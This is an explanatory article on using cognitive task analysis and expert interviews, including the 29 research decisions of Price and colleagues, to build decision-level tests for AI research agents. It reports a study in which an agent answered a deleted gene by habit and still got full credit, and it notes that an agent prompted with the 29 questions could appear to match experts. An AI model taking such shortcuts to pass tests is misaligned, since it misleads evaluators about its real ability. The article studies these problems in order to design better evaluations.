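# Testing AI research agents on the decisions scientists make: what interviews with experts can and cannot measure

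## Why test an AI research agent on its decisions and not only on its results?

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly structured interviews, for finding out how skilled people think at work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people do their jobs and use their equipment, have used it with fire commanders, nurses and fighter pilots. Others have used it with scientists to list the decisions that research requires, such as what to measure or when to stop trusting a result. Such a list could also be used to design tests for AI systems that do research.

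The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines an AI agent in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a system that pursues goals autonomously. Such a system uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to complete the task. An AI research agent is a language model with tools that carries out steps of research in this way, such as planning an experiment, running it and interpreting the data. Unlike human scientists, it leaves a full record of its steps, called a trajectory. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) calls such agents the first researchers "whose whole working process is on record".

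A capability evaluation tests how well an AI system performs certain tasks. People run these evaluations for different reasons; NAAIMES mentions comparing models and judging the risk that someone will misuse one for cyberattacks. The reason affects what the test has to score. Someone who wants a ranking may need only results, but someone considering giving an agent an unsolved problem would want to know how it got its existing results.

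### Outcome scores and decision scores

An outcome score grades the final product of a task, such as a correct answer or a working method. Nearly all existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for research agents grade this final product, according to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). A decision score grades the agent's choice at one decision point, or summarizes several such grades. A decision point is a moment in a project when the researcher must choose between actions without enough information to be certain.

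In a hypothetical case, a laboratory's yeast has grown slowly since March, and three agents have to find out why. Each can read the lab's records and order a few experiments. Two things changed in March: the lab bought its growth medium from a new supplier, and it moved the cultures to a new incubator. The new medium is the cause. Agent A orders a crossed experiment that tests the old and new medium in both the old and new incubators. It finds slow growth with the new medium in both, and answers "the medium". Agent B orders no experiments. It also answers "the medium", because the troubleshooting guides in its training data mostly list that as the cause of slow growth. Agent C orders the same crossed experiment as A, but a bug in its analysis script swaps two column labels, so it answers "the incubator".

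Scoring by outcome gives A and B full marks and C none, while scoring by choice of experiment puts A and C level, ahead of B. Both scorings are valid. If the lab only wants its yeast back, B was the cheapest of the three, but its method will fail the next time an incubator is at fault. C needs someone to check its code much more than it needs better judgement.

Real agents have behaved like Agent B. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from a dataset. They then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells in the dataset. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full credit.

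A longer benchmark averages out lucky guesses, but it won't expose Agent B if B's shortcut works on most of the questions. Zhang and Li ran agents built on Anthropic's Claude models on 18 questions about single-cell data. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the removal of the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it, the figure fell to 41%. They used a small set of questions from one field, chosen because a simple statistic could settle them, so the percentages may not carry over to other kinds of research, though shortcuts probably inflate scores there too.

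Agent C has the opposite problem. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run can go wrong in its choices, its use of tools or its execution, so the final result alone does not show which choices were appropriate. The cause is even harder to identify when agents pick their own research question, because a weak paper may then reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tries to separate these by scoring what an agent chooses to pursue, whether it turns that choice into a valid result, and how it uses the feedback. These separate scores would correctly show that Agent C chooses well but executes badly.

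Testing decisions can also help evaluate agents on problems without known answers. Most benchmarks for research agents can grade a submission only because, as *Into the Unknown* puts it, a human has already done the work. On an open problem, there may be nothing to compare the result with for years, but a panel of scientists can sometimes judge a choice of experiment long before anyone knows how the project ends.

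These scores are valid to the extent that evidence supports reading them as measures of the abilities they are named after. The idea of validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of validity. Decision scores need such evidence too. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and a multiple-choice question about the next experiment is very easy to score.

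### Where cognitive task analysis comes from

The interviewing tradition began with job analysis. In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) introduced a way to study work through particular episodes. According to a University of Warwick compilation, its purpose was to identify the critical requirements for success in a job. Flanagan developed the technique formally after the Second World War and applied it widely in industry to help firms select staff and design procedures and equipment.

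The term "cognitive task analysis" came into use in the 1970s. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, connects it with a change in work, as machines took over physical and repetitive tasks and the tasks left to people consisted increasingly of judgement, which an observer can't see. Trainers wanted to know how to get novices to think more like experts. Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning from stored facts and rules, had a similar problem because someone first had to get those facts and rules from the specialist.

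Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, described the critical decision method, which they had developed for this purpose. The interviewer goes back over one real incident several times with set questions about cues, options and reasons. They called the method in some ways an extension of Flanagan's technique, but the two have different aims. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, explain that Flanagan's technique describes what a person did in an incident, while cognitive task analysis uses the incident to study the thinking behind it. If a biologist had solved the yeast problem, an analyst using Flanagan's technique would record that she ran a crossed experiment and that it worked. A cognitive task analyst would also ask what made her suspect the medium, which other tests she had considered,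 and what she expected to see.

The analyst's final product depends on the project. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists products including inventories of the cues that experts rely on and tables of cognitive requirements for people who design courses or computer systems. Another possible product is a decision list, which is the set of decision points identified by analyzing interviews.

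Plenty of trained people can handle a field's routine problems, which textbooks cover. Klein and MacGregor argue that experts matter most on rare problems, where the task description leaves out the telling cues and the procedures leave out the causes at work. This is one reason not to rely on the manuals and job descriptions that most jobs already have. Klein and MacGregor also deny that expertise is a sum of small skills. They compare it to fluency in a language, which no inventory of vocabulary, syntax and phonetic rules explains.

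The other part of the case is tacit knowledge, which a person uses in doing something but cannot readily put into words. If experts can't express what they know, nobody can write it down in a manual. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes this problem for trainers, noting that experts may perform a task perfectly well but be unable to describe their thought processes or the rationale for them.

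This makes an interview look like an odd instrument, since it relies on what people say. Klein and MacGregor address the problem by asking about real incidents that were out of the ordinary and went well only because of the person's expertise. Experts have little to report about routine work, because the knowledge has become automatic. They are novices at unfamiliar puzzles, so their answers to those reveal general reasoning and not much about their field.

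There is some evidence that this works. Militello cites interview studies of nurses that brought out aspects of nursing expertise missing from the existing training materials, and an independent sample of nurses judged the findings accurate and useful. Their judgment is good evidence that the findings make sense to the profession, but weaker evidence that they describe what the nurses interviewed were thinking. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of training designed with cognitive task analysis, which found a large effect of 0.871 standard deviations. This supports the view that the interviews capture something worth teaching to people, though material that is good for teaching people doesn't necessarily make a good test, especially for an AI.

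### The proposal, and what it might claim

The proposal is to interview scientists about real projects, list the decisions they describe, and test an agent on each one. One list, from interviews by Price and colleagues, has 29 decisions.

Lists of research decisions can also be made without interviews. Zeng and colleagues defined their own taxonomy of 24 types of research decision. *SciΠvot* (2026) identifies decisions in completed projects where a senior researcher corrected the plan. Interviews might catch decisions that both of these methods miss, because a taxonomy includes only the decisions its writer thinks of, and a record of corrections omits decisions that went right without comment. But scientists in interviews can report only the choices they noticed making.

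Brown and colleagues, who advocate cognitive task analysis, think it suits discovery and the early stages of building a theory. They consider it unlikely to suit studies that seek generalisable knowledge or a quantitative comparison of two groups, and testing agents against experts is such a comparison. This doesn't rule out the proposal, because the interviews would supply the questions and the scoring would rely on something else. But any credibility the method has earned in training design doesn't extend to the scores.

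If an agent does well on such a test, people could draw quite different conclusions, and each would need different evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that the agent makes the necessary decisions at all, where a careless researcher would not notice that a choice was needed. Agent B fails here because it never considered which experiment to run. Evidence of this ability comes from the trajectory of an agent working without prompts. A test that stops the agent and asks "which experiment next?" can't provide it, because the agent learns from the question that there is a decision to make. *SciΠvot* supplies even more, giving its evaluators two ready-made plans and asking which is more likely to advance the science. This deliberately separates judging plans from coming up with them, so a good score there doesn't measure the ability to come up with them.

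The stronger conclusion, that the agent makes these decisions well, requires a standard for scoring each choice, which cognitive task analysis does not provide. Brown and colleagues list among the method's core assumptions that the researcher tries only to understand how an expert reached a choice, not to judge whether it was valid. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, count something as a research decision only if it has "a defensible ground truth" to score an answer against. Many of the choices that scientists describe in interviews may well have no such ground truth, or none that anyone could have known at the time.

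The boldest conclusion is that the agent makes its decisions for the same reasons an expert would. An expert who orders the crossed experiment is presumably working from a predictive model, a simplified picture of the problem's key features and the mechanism linking them, which she uses to predict what will happen. Agent A may have such a model, or it may only have a habit of ordering a crossed experiment whenever two things changed at once. In the yeast case, both lead to the same choice and the same marks. They would lead to different choices if the records showed that growth slowed a week before the new medium arrived. The expert would then stop suspecting the medium, but an agent with only the habit would still order the crossed experiment.

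Zhang and Li prove a version of this point for answers drawn from data. For any run, two agents could produce the same complete trajectory and final answer on the original data, yet respond differently when the data change. A grader who sees only the original run has to give them the same score. The proof concerns final answers, but the argument applies equally to a choice at a decision point. It holds even when the trajectory includes a sensible explanation of the choice, because both agents would have written the same explanation. To tell the agents apart, a tester has to change the situation and see whether the choice changes.

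## How does a critical decision interview work?

In a critical decision interview, an expert spends about two hours going through one real incident several times, in more detail each time. Klein and MacGregor developed the method with fire commanders. In one of the incidents, a tanker truck full of jet fuel overturned and caught fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour, about fifty feet from a second tanker. The fire chief who took charge had never dealt with a tanker fire.

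### From the story to the decision points

The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor looked for recent ones, usually from the previous three months. The tanker fire was 18 months old, but they thought people remembered such events quite well even after a year. They wanted incidents that someone with less experience might have handled badly. They also accepted incidents involving mistakes, because mistakes show how people use what they know.

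Klein and MacGregor note that vivid and recent events come to mind more easily, which can bias which events an expert chooses to describe. A biologist would probably pick the contamination that nearly ruined a project and leave out the many small choices that kept other projects on track.

Next, the expert tells the whole story while the interviewer takes notes and mostly keeps quiet. Klein and MacGregor wanted the fire officers to see the interviewer as a listener, not an interrogator, and to tell the story with their own emphasis. Interviewers who ask questions too early also reveal what they consider important.

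On the second pass, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline of the order of events, how long each took, and what the expert knew at each moment. Often the expert also draws a map. The timeline clears up contradictions, and going over the events from a different angle helps the expert remember more, an effect that Klein and MacGregor link to research on eyewitnesses. They could check some details against the fire department's incident reports. An interviewer could use a scientist's lab notebook in the same way.

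The analyst then marks the decision points on the timeline. Klein and MacGregor count any moment when the expert could have acted differently, even if only a less experienced person would have. For instance, the chief at the tanker fire held his crew back until they had set up streams of water to protect themselves. He may not have felt that he was deciding anything, but a newer officer might have sent the crew straight in. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that a decision point is therefore partly the analyst's inference, so any decision list built from such interviews must also be partly inferred.

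### The recognition-primed decision model

In textbook decision analysis, the decision maker lists all possible actions and estimates how likely and how valuable each outcome of each action is. They multiply each outcome's likelihood by its value, add up the products for each action, and pick the action with the highest total. If experts made decisions this way, an interviewer could ask them for the list and the estimates.

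In Klein's earlier interviews, fire commanders seldom reported considering more than one option. Klein and MacGregor explain this with the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognizes a situation as a familiar type and therefore knows what can be achieved, which cues to watch, what will probably happen next, and what people usually do. The expert considers the usual action first and often considers no others.

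The model has three forms. In the simplest, the expert recognizes the situation and acts. A commander sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls a second alarm. In the second, the expert has time to check the action by imagining it. The leader of a rescue team knows what he wants to do, but runs through it in his mind once or twice before giving the order.

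In the third form, the expert considers several options one after another. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from a highway overpass. He thought of the usual harness, realized it wouldn't work, rejected a second standard device, and then thought of a ladder belt. He imagined the rescue with the belt, found no problem, and went ahead. He never compared the strengths and weaknesses of the three options.

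These forms differ in how much they rely on a predictive model. The commander on the overpass had to foresee how each device would fail, which required some picture of how a limp body hangs in a harness. The commander who called the second alarm might also have had a predictive model, but a learned association between a spreading fire and a second alarm would have been enough.

The model may not fit scientists as well, because Klein and MacGregor studied mostly people in a hurry. Part of their case against textbook decision analysis is that it works badly when there is less than a minute to respond. A scientist choosing an experiment usually has days, which is enough time to compare several options properly.

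The other reason is that the model and the method were developed together. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor derived the model from their studies of fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, engineers, paramedics and programmers, then used it as the theory behind the method, which they presented to a wider readership in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989). Interviewers who expect recognition will ask about it, so their interviews are weak evidence that the model is right. But the method doesn't depend on the model being right, because questions about cues and expectations are worth asking even if the expert compared several options.

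### The probing pass and the what-if pass

On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each decision point and asks prepared questions, called probes. The table lists the main kinds of probes, with examples from the studies that Klein and MacGregor describe.

| Probe | What the interviewer wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or smelled | The color of the smoke, a sign of how hot the fire was |
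| Causal factors | What affected how the situation would develop | The construction of a roof, which determined whether a crew could go onto it |
| Goals | What the expert was trying to achieve, and whether that changed | Giving up on putting out the fire and evacuating the residents |
| Options | What else the expert could have done | A harness, a strap or a ladder belt |
| Analogues | Which earlier case came to mind | A billboard that fell into the street when its supports burned, which led a commander to move a crowd back |
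| Missing information | What the expert would have liked to know | The exact position of enemy forces |

The fire officers also estimated how confident they were in their information, how conscious they had been of making a decision, and how much time pressure they had felt on a scale from 1 to 4. Interviewers don't use every probe in every interview. With information-systems staff, for example, they left out questions about sights and sounds and concentrated on concepts.

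Cues are the hardest information to get. Klein and MacGregor found that experts had trouble naming them when they had recognized a situation quickly, and less trouble when they had time to deliberate. This is a problem because expertise is supposed to show in quick recognition. The tanker interview did bring out one such cue. On arriving, the chief saw that the tank had split lengthwise and felt relieved, because a tank broken in half would have been more likely to explode.

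In the last pass, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the expert had not acted, or had acted differently. Klein and MacGregor found this one of the more useful kinds of question in their study of wildland firefighters, because the answers showed what the commanders had expected and why they had acted.

The interviewer also asks how a less experienced person might have behaved and where mistakes were most likely. The answers help identify decision points that the expert passed through without noticing. But they are the expert's guesses about novices, and someone who was last a novice twenty years ago may guess badly. Interviewing novices as well is safer. In a study of tank platoon leaders, researchers compared students' and instructors' interpretations of the same decisions and found that the instructors were more sensitive to details of the context.

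One way to write up the results is a situation awareness record, which follows how the expert's understanding changed. It starts with the first cues and goals and the decisions based on them. The analyst then adds an entry for each point where the expert received new information, and labels it an elaboration if the goals only became more specific, or a shift if the expert replaced them.

Some events are hard to classify. When a storm sewer exploded behind the chief at the tanker fire, he realized that burning fuel had got into the sewers, called another alarm, and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers. This event fits neither category well because he had a new goal but kept the old one.

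A decision point analysis classifies each choice. For city fires, the analyst noted whether the commander had considered options one at a time or together, and whether the option was standard procedure, something any competent officer would have thought of, or new. Klein and MacGregor thought this classification was useful mainly for basic research. For practical purposes, they valued the stories themselves. One sponsor was thinking of building an expert system to do the work of data analysts, but abandoned the project after reading short case studies of the analysts' expertise.

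### From an answer to a row in a table

An invented interview shows how the method might work in a laboratory. A biochemist's group was looking for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme. They tested two thousand, and one stopped the enzyme almost completely, although it was chemically unlike any compound known to block it. Her first account is short: "We had a beautiful hit, I didn't trust it, I added detergent and it went away."

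The timeline adds detail to this account. The result came on Monday. On Tuesday she measured the effect at a range of concentrations, on Wednesday she repeated the measurement with a little detergent, and on Thursday the group dropped the compound. The interviewer marks Tuesday evening as a decision point because the scientist could have responded in several ways to the curve she had just measured.

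The interviewer asks what bothered her about that curve. She says it was too steep, going from no effect to full effect over a fourfold increase in concentration. When individual molecules of a compound block an enzyme, the effect normally grows gradually, over a nearly hundredfold range of concentrations. The interviewer then asks whether she had seen a curve like that before. "When I was a postdoc," she says. "We lost four months to a compound that just clumped." Some compounds form clumps in water that soak up the enzyme, and this looks like a real block.

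She is vaguer when the interviewer asks what other options she had: "I could have ordered a fresh batch, I suppose, in case it was contaminated. Or asked for a crystal structure. I didn't really think about it, detergent takes an afternoon." But she had definite expectations for the detergent test. Detergent breaks up clumps, so the effect would disappear if clumps were causing it and stay if the compound really bound to the enzyme. Finally, the interviewer asks what a new student would have done. She answers, "Run it three more times, get the same curve three times, and order fifty compounds like it."

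The analyst turns these answers into one row of a decision table:

| Decision | Cues | Options | Expectation | Novice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which test to run next on a compound that blocks the enzyme unexpectedly well | Effect goes from none to full over a fourfold rise in concentration; compound unlike known blockers | Add detergent (chosen); order a fresh batch; get a crystal structure | Detergent removes the effect if the compound clumps, and makes no difference if it binds to the enzyme | Repeats the measurement, takes the agreement as confirmation, and orders similar compounds |

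The expert came up with two of the three options only because the interviewer asked, but from the table row she seems to have been considering all three when she made the decision. An agent answering a multiple-choice question based on this row would have to compare options that the expert never compared.

The expectation column is the most important one for finding out whether she has a predictive model. Without it, the row contains only the rule "if the curve is steep, add detergent," which an agent could pick up from published lab protocols without knowing anything about clumps. A what-if question can provide more evidence. Asked what she would have done if the lab had no detergent, she says, "Then I'd have used ten times as much enzyme. The clumps can only soak up so much." Her answer follows from the mechanism, not the rule. She might have memorized this second test too, so an interviewer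 who wants to know whether she has a predictive model should ask several such questions.

### What other methods capture and cost

Learning to run these interviews takes a long apprenticeship, according to Militello, who helped develop a simpler version for practitioners without a background in cognitive psychology. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton, 1998) describes this version, which consists of three interviews. In the first, the expert breaks the task into a few broad steps and says which need difficult thinking, and the interviewer draws the steps as a task diagram. In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through types of expertise, such as improvising or noticing things that others miss, and asks for a real example of each. In the third, the simulation interview, the expert works through a scenario that the interviewer supplies.

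The analyst usually combines the results in a cognitive demands table. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the table can record what a person found difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that helped. It covers more of a job than a single incident would. Giving every expert the same scenario also makes their answers easier to compare, which helps anyone who later wants an answer key. But the scenario contains only the cues its writer thought to include, and a real incident may have depended on one that nobody would have thought of.

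Any of these interviews takes a lot of work to run with a large sample. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation Study of High-Risk Healthcare Events* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and then gave interviews about their decisions. The researchers had trouble training the interviewers, keeping the technique uniform across a large and scattered team, and analyzing so much material.

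In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. The researcher controls the problem and doesn't have to rely on people's memories. Klein and MacGregor gave up that control because non-routine fires can't be scheduled and people are usually unwilling to think aloud during one. Scientists could think aloud while interpreting a graph, but could hardly do so throughout an eighteen-month project. An AI agent's trajectory is more like a think-aloud record than an interview, since the agent produces it while working. Comparing agents with interviewed scientists therefore means comparing a record made during the work with an account reconstructed afterward.

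Observers in the workplace see what people do, including things nobody would think to mention, but not why they do it, and they may need to stay for months. Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist who observed biologists in their laboratories, found that all of them regularly used analogies. Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert processes visible*, found through interviews that theoretical physicists also use analogies, both to get ideas for projects and to get past conceptual problems. The agreement is loose because the fields differ, but it suggests that interviews can pick up at least some of what an observer would see.

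### Interviews with scientists

Verostek and colleagues interviewed 11 theoretical physicists, using a protocol that combined the critical decision method with the applied version. They had to change the unit of study, because a theorist's work has few incidents in the firefighting sense. Each physicist instead described one recently completed project. (Price and colleagues at Stanford, who produced the list of 29 decisions, also asked each scientist about a particular problem from their research.)

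The interviewer first asked the scientist for about ten main stages of the project and typed them into a document both could see, which served as the task diagram. The interviewer then went back through the stages with probes such as "How did you know this project was doable and significant?" Each interview took 60 to 90 minutes, less than a fire commander's, but covered work that could have lasted years, so it can't have gone into nearly as much detail.

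In the first five interviews they analyzed, Verostek and colleagues counted 663 actions and 326 instances of what they called sensemaking, such as realizing or working something out. They could link only about half of these to a cue the physicist had mentioned. In a decision table, the cue column would be empty for the other half. An empty cell could mean that there was no particular cue, that the physicist had forgotten it, or that the interviewer hadn't asked.

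A second paper on these interviews, *Making expert cognitive processes visible* (2022), follows an astrophysicist, called Dr. Dunn, through one decision. He was considering a theory about the magnetic fields of large objects in space. The sun's magnetic field reverses on a known timescale, and the theory predicted that the reversal would take about as long as turbulence needs to spread the field. He made a rough estimate of that time, found it agreed reasonably well with the observations, and went on. He told the interviewers that he avoids detailed calculations "until I can see the path from beginning to end".

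Dr. Dunn did this with algebra, much as someone might imagine a rescue before ordering it. Dr. Costa, a biophysicist in the same study, fits the recognition-primed model even better, because she knew which method to use as soon as she heard the question. Dr. Erdogan, a particle physicist who wanted to work on turbulence, fits it less well. He spent more than a year reading, giving talks and teaching a course before he found a place to start, which was a conserved quantity of a kind he knew well from his own field. Recognition played a part, but only after all that work, which the model doesn't describe.

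All the theorists said they had been fairly sure of the outcome before starting detailed calculations, or at least confident that the direction would produce something useful. This may reflect how theorists choose projects, but the researchers asked about completed projects, and the theorists may have felt just as confident about the ones they later abandoned. Interviewers who want to study decisions to give up would have to ask about failures directly.

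Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used interviews to study which parts of scientific work to automate and which to leave partly to people (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*). They interviewed 12 researchers who annotate genomes, which means finding the genes in a DNA sequence and working out what they do, and 4 who crystallize proteins so that X-rays can reveal their structure. These interviews followed the applied method, with an extra round of questions from the critical decision method. Another 8 people, who digitize collections of biological specimens, had too little time for these interviews, so the CSIRO team interviewed them as a group and watched them work.

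The researchers made a cognitive demands table for each person interviewed individually, merged the tables within each field, and divided each kind of work into three steps. Two researchers then rated nearly every step on 18 criteria, such as how much uncertainty it involves and whether it depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. They gave opposite answers on about a fifth of the ratings and had to discuss them. Both used the same tables and notes, so at least some of the disagreement must have come from interpretation. Anyone who turns interviews into test questions will face the same problem. Irons and colleagues also point out that the method focuses on demanding decisions, so it can miss work that is troublesome but doesn't require much thought.

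Protein crystallization is largely trial and error, because nobody can predict which conditions will make a given protein crystallize. When a first set of conditions produces crystals that are promising but not good enough, the scientist has to choose the next set. In their study, this choice got the highest rating for uncertainty, because researchers don't know how the experimental factors cause the outcome. The experts presumably choose better than a beginner would, but they may rely on experience with similar proteins and have little idea of the mechanism. An agent that matched their choices would have shown good judgement, but the match wouldn't show that it shared the experts' predictive model, because they may not have one for this choice.

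## What decisions do scientists report making?

Price, Kim, Burkholder and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 experts in science, engineering and medicine for *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*. The experts described nearly the same decisions, 29 in all. Experts in every field used predictive models, though crystallographers may choose their next set of conditions without one.

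The study grew out of teaching. Carl Wieman, the Nobel laureate in physics who led the group, had wondered for decades why students' results in physics courses had so little to do with their ability to do research. In *How to become a successful physicist*, Wieman (2022) attributes this to textbook problems, which supply all the information and have a single path to the answer. Typical homework therefore calls for only two or three of the 29 decisions. A student can get top marks without ever deciding what to measure, and the same may be true of an AI system that does well on exam questions.

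### From interviews to a list

The group held 22 informal interviews and 31 structured ones with 52 experts, so one person must have given two. They recruited the experts through their own networks. In each structured interview, an expert spent about an hour describing how they had eventually solved one problem from their work.

The researchers then coded the interviews, marking the decisions in what each expert had said. They looked for decision points, where the expert had chosen between competing actions without being certain. Wieman and Price explain in a chapter for the OECD that an expert with complete information would only have had to follow a procedure.

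The coders counted an action as a decision if it implied a choice between alternatives, even if the expert didn't say "I decided". They had to know the field well to spot these implied decisions. Someone who knew no biochemistry might take "I added detergent" for a routine step and not realize that the biochemist could have ordered a fresh batch of the compound instead.

These inferences had only a small effect on the results. The group used 34 codes, which covered the 29 decisions and five general themes such as keeping up with the field. That makes 1,054 possible marks across 31 interviews, and the coders labelled 65 of them "implied". On average, the coders found 85% of the 29 decisions in each interview. Without the implied ones, the average would still be at least 78%.

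An earlier version of the list had 42 decisions, and the 29 in the final version are broad. One of them, the plan for getting information, covers designing an experiment, searching the literature, talking to experts and running a simulation. A more detailed list could include these as four separate decisions, so the total depends on how broadly each decision is defined.

Price and colleagues compared their coding of two interviews to see whether different coders would mark the same decisions. The coders agreed on 97% of the codes, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance. Correcting for chance is important here because most decisions came up in most interviews. Two coders who each ticked 85% of the boxes at random would already agree about three quarters of the time.

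The kappas are good, but they come from just two interviews. They also show only that people who have the list can apply it consistently. A second team that started without the list might have come up with different categories.

### The 29 decisions

The percentages in this table are the share of the 31 structured interviews in which each decision came up.

| Group | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Selection and goals | 1. What is important in the field? (61%) 2. Does the problem fit my expertise? (77%) 3. What are the goals and constraints? (100%) |
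| Framing the problem | 4. Which features and information matter? (100%) 5. Which predictive model applies? (100%) 6. How can I narrow the problem down? (97%) 7. Which related problems could help? (97%) 8. What are potential solutions? (100%) 9. Is the problem solvable? (74%) |
| Planning | 10. Which simplifications are appropriate? (81%) 11. How can I split the problem into parts? (68%) 12. Which areas are most difficult or uncertain? (90%) 13. What information do I need? (100%) 14. What are the priorities? (87%) 15. What is the plan for getting the information? (100%) |
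| Interpreting information and choosing solutions | 16. Which calculations and analyses should I do? (81%) 17. How should I organize the information? (68%) 18. How believable is it? (77%) 19. How does it compare with predictions? (100%) 20. Are there significant anomalies? (71%) 21. Which conclusions are appropriate? (97%) 22. Which solution is best? (97%) |
| Reflecting | 23. Do my simplifications still hold? (77%) 24. Do I need more knowledge? (84%) 25. How well is the approach working? (94%) 26. How good is the solution? (100%) |
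| Implications and communication | 27. What are the broader implications? (65%) 28. Who is the audience? (55%) 29. How should I present the work? (68%) |

Wieman and Price illustrate all 29 decisions with the work of an ecology professor. After hearing about a study of fish migration, she decided to analyze published research to find out whether migration patterns were changing across animal species. She had to choose which environmental factors to analyze (decision 4), and she needed some idea of how those factors were connected to migration (5). She also had to decide whether to study all migrating animals or a more practical subset (6), and whether enough published analyses existed to make the project possible (9).

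She then had to decide whether she could group different species together (10) or should analyze different types of animals separately (11). As she read the papers, she had to decide whether to take their conclusions at face value (18). She concluded that migration is changing broadly, but for different reasons in different types of animals, and had to judge how far the data justified this conclusion (21). She also reconsidered her grouping of the species (23) and asked which animals her conclusions were reliable for, since she had little data on some of them (26).

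John Airey summarizes the study for university teachers in Stockholm University's *How experts solve problems*. He writes that nobody had known that experts in such a wide range of fields make the same fairly small set of decisions, though people commonly react to the study by saying there is nothing new in it.

Eight of the decisions came up in every interview. Those mentioned least often concern choosing a problem and presenting the results. Only 55% of the experts mentioned deciding on an audience, but the others presumably also knew who would read their work. In an hour-long interview about solving a problem, some may not have got to publication. An engineer whose employer assigns the problem may not need to judge what is important in the field. The percentages therefore reflect how often a decision came up in the interviews. They are a poor guide to how often scientists make it, and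 they don't measure its importance.

The numbering doesn't reflect a fixed order either. Some experts began with what was important in their field, others with a curious observation, and they often returned to a decision when new information came in. Airey cautions against assuming a fixed order, using an example from physics teaching. Physicists turned out to often start in the middle of a problem and move back and forth, although in 1991 the physics educator Alan van Heuvelen had suggested in "Learning to think like a physicist" that students should first draw a sketch, then add the forces, and only then write equations.

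### What a predictive model contains

Experts used predictive models to make most of these decisions. They chose a model early in the project and revisited that choice as results arrived. Wieman and Price divide such a model into the key features of the problem, the relationships between them, and a mechanism that explains those relationships.

One of their examples is electric current. The features are voltage, resistance and current. The current rises with voltage and falls with resistance. The mechanism is that the voltage pushes electrons through a material that resists them. A physicist can use this model to predict that doubling the voltage will double the current.

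The simple version ignores that a current heats the wire, which can raise its resistance. This doesn't matter for a thick copper cable, but the filament of an old-fashioned light bulb has roughly ten times as much resistance when lit, so someone studying bulbs needs a fuller model. Choosing how much mechanism to include is part of decision 5.

In the ecology example, a population with plenty of food grows until the food runs out or predators kill more of it. If a rabbit population has stopped growing for lack of food, the rabbits should be thin, but if predators are the limit, the survivors should be well fed. An ecologist with this model therefore has a reason to weigh some rabbits.

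Experts also revise their models. Wieman imagines a physicist who uses laser light to slow atoms down. Her first model includes the momentum of the light and of the atoms, and the Doppler shift, which makes the amount of light an atom scatters depend on its speed. She decides that her data are reliable (18), but they don't match the model's predictions (19). So she revises the model to include how the light itself shifts the frequencies the atoms absorb, by different amounts in different parts of the beam.

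The evidence that experts work this way comes mostly from their own accounts. They said they continually ran thought experiments with their models, and in every structured interview they described choosing a model and comparing results with predictions. But anyone who spends an hour explaining a project to an interviewer will probably describe its key features and how they fit together, even if they worked these out only after doing the research.

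The choice of projects may also have favored predictive models. The experts discussed problems they had solved, and a solved problem usually comes with an explanation of why the solution worked. A crystallographer who got a good crystal by chance on the hundredth set of conditions has less to explain, and might well pick another project for the interview.

### Which decisions, but not how experts made them

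Wieman and Price explain that the group coded which decisions the experts had to make, but not how they chose between the alternatives. The decisions were the same across fields, but the ways of making them varied greatly by field and by person. For example, a plan for getting information (decision 15) may involve building equipment and collecting data for a long time for a physicist, but only a simple blood test for a doctor.

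This made the list general, but it also left out the knowledge behind a good choice, so a colleague who made the ecologist's 29 decisions badly would have received the same codes. Her example includes her questions but almost none of her answers. It omits which species she grouped together and what she knew about them that made this reasonable.

Wieman and Price believe that researchers can measure these decisions only within a particular field, because how experts make them is "completely intertwined with the discipline and the problem". Wieman calls problem-solving without knowledge a meaningless concept. On this view, researchers can test whether an ecologist judges ecological data well, but there is no general skill of judging data to test.

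An AI agent could easily match the experts on everything the group coded. A developer could put the 29 questions into the agent's instructions, and its trajectory would contain 29 decisions, probably with a sensible reason for each. Wieman and Price contrast such decisions with procedures, which a computer could carry out. But a language model will readily choose between options when information is incomplete, whether or not it has the knowledge to choose well.

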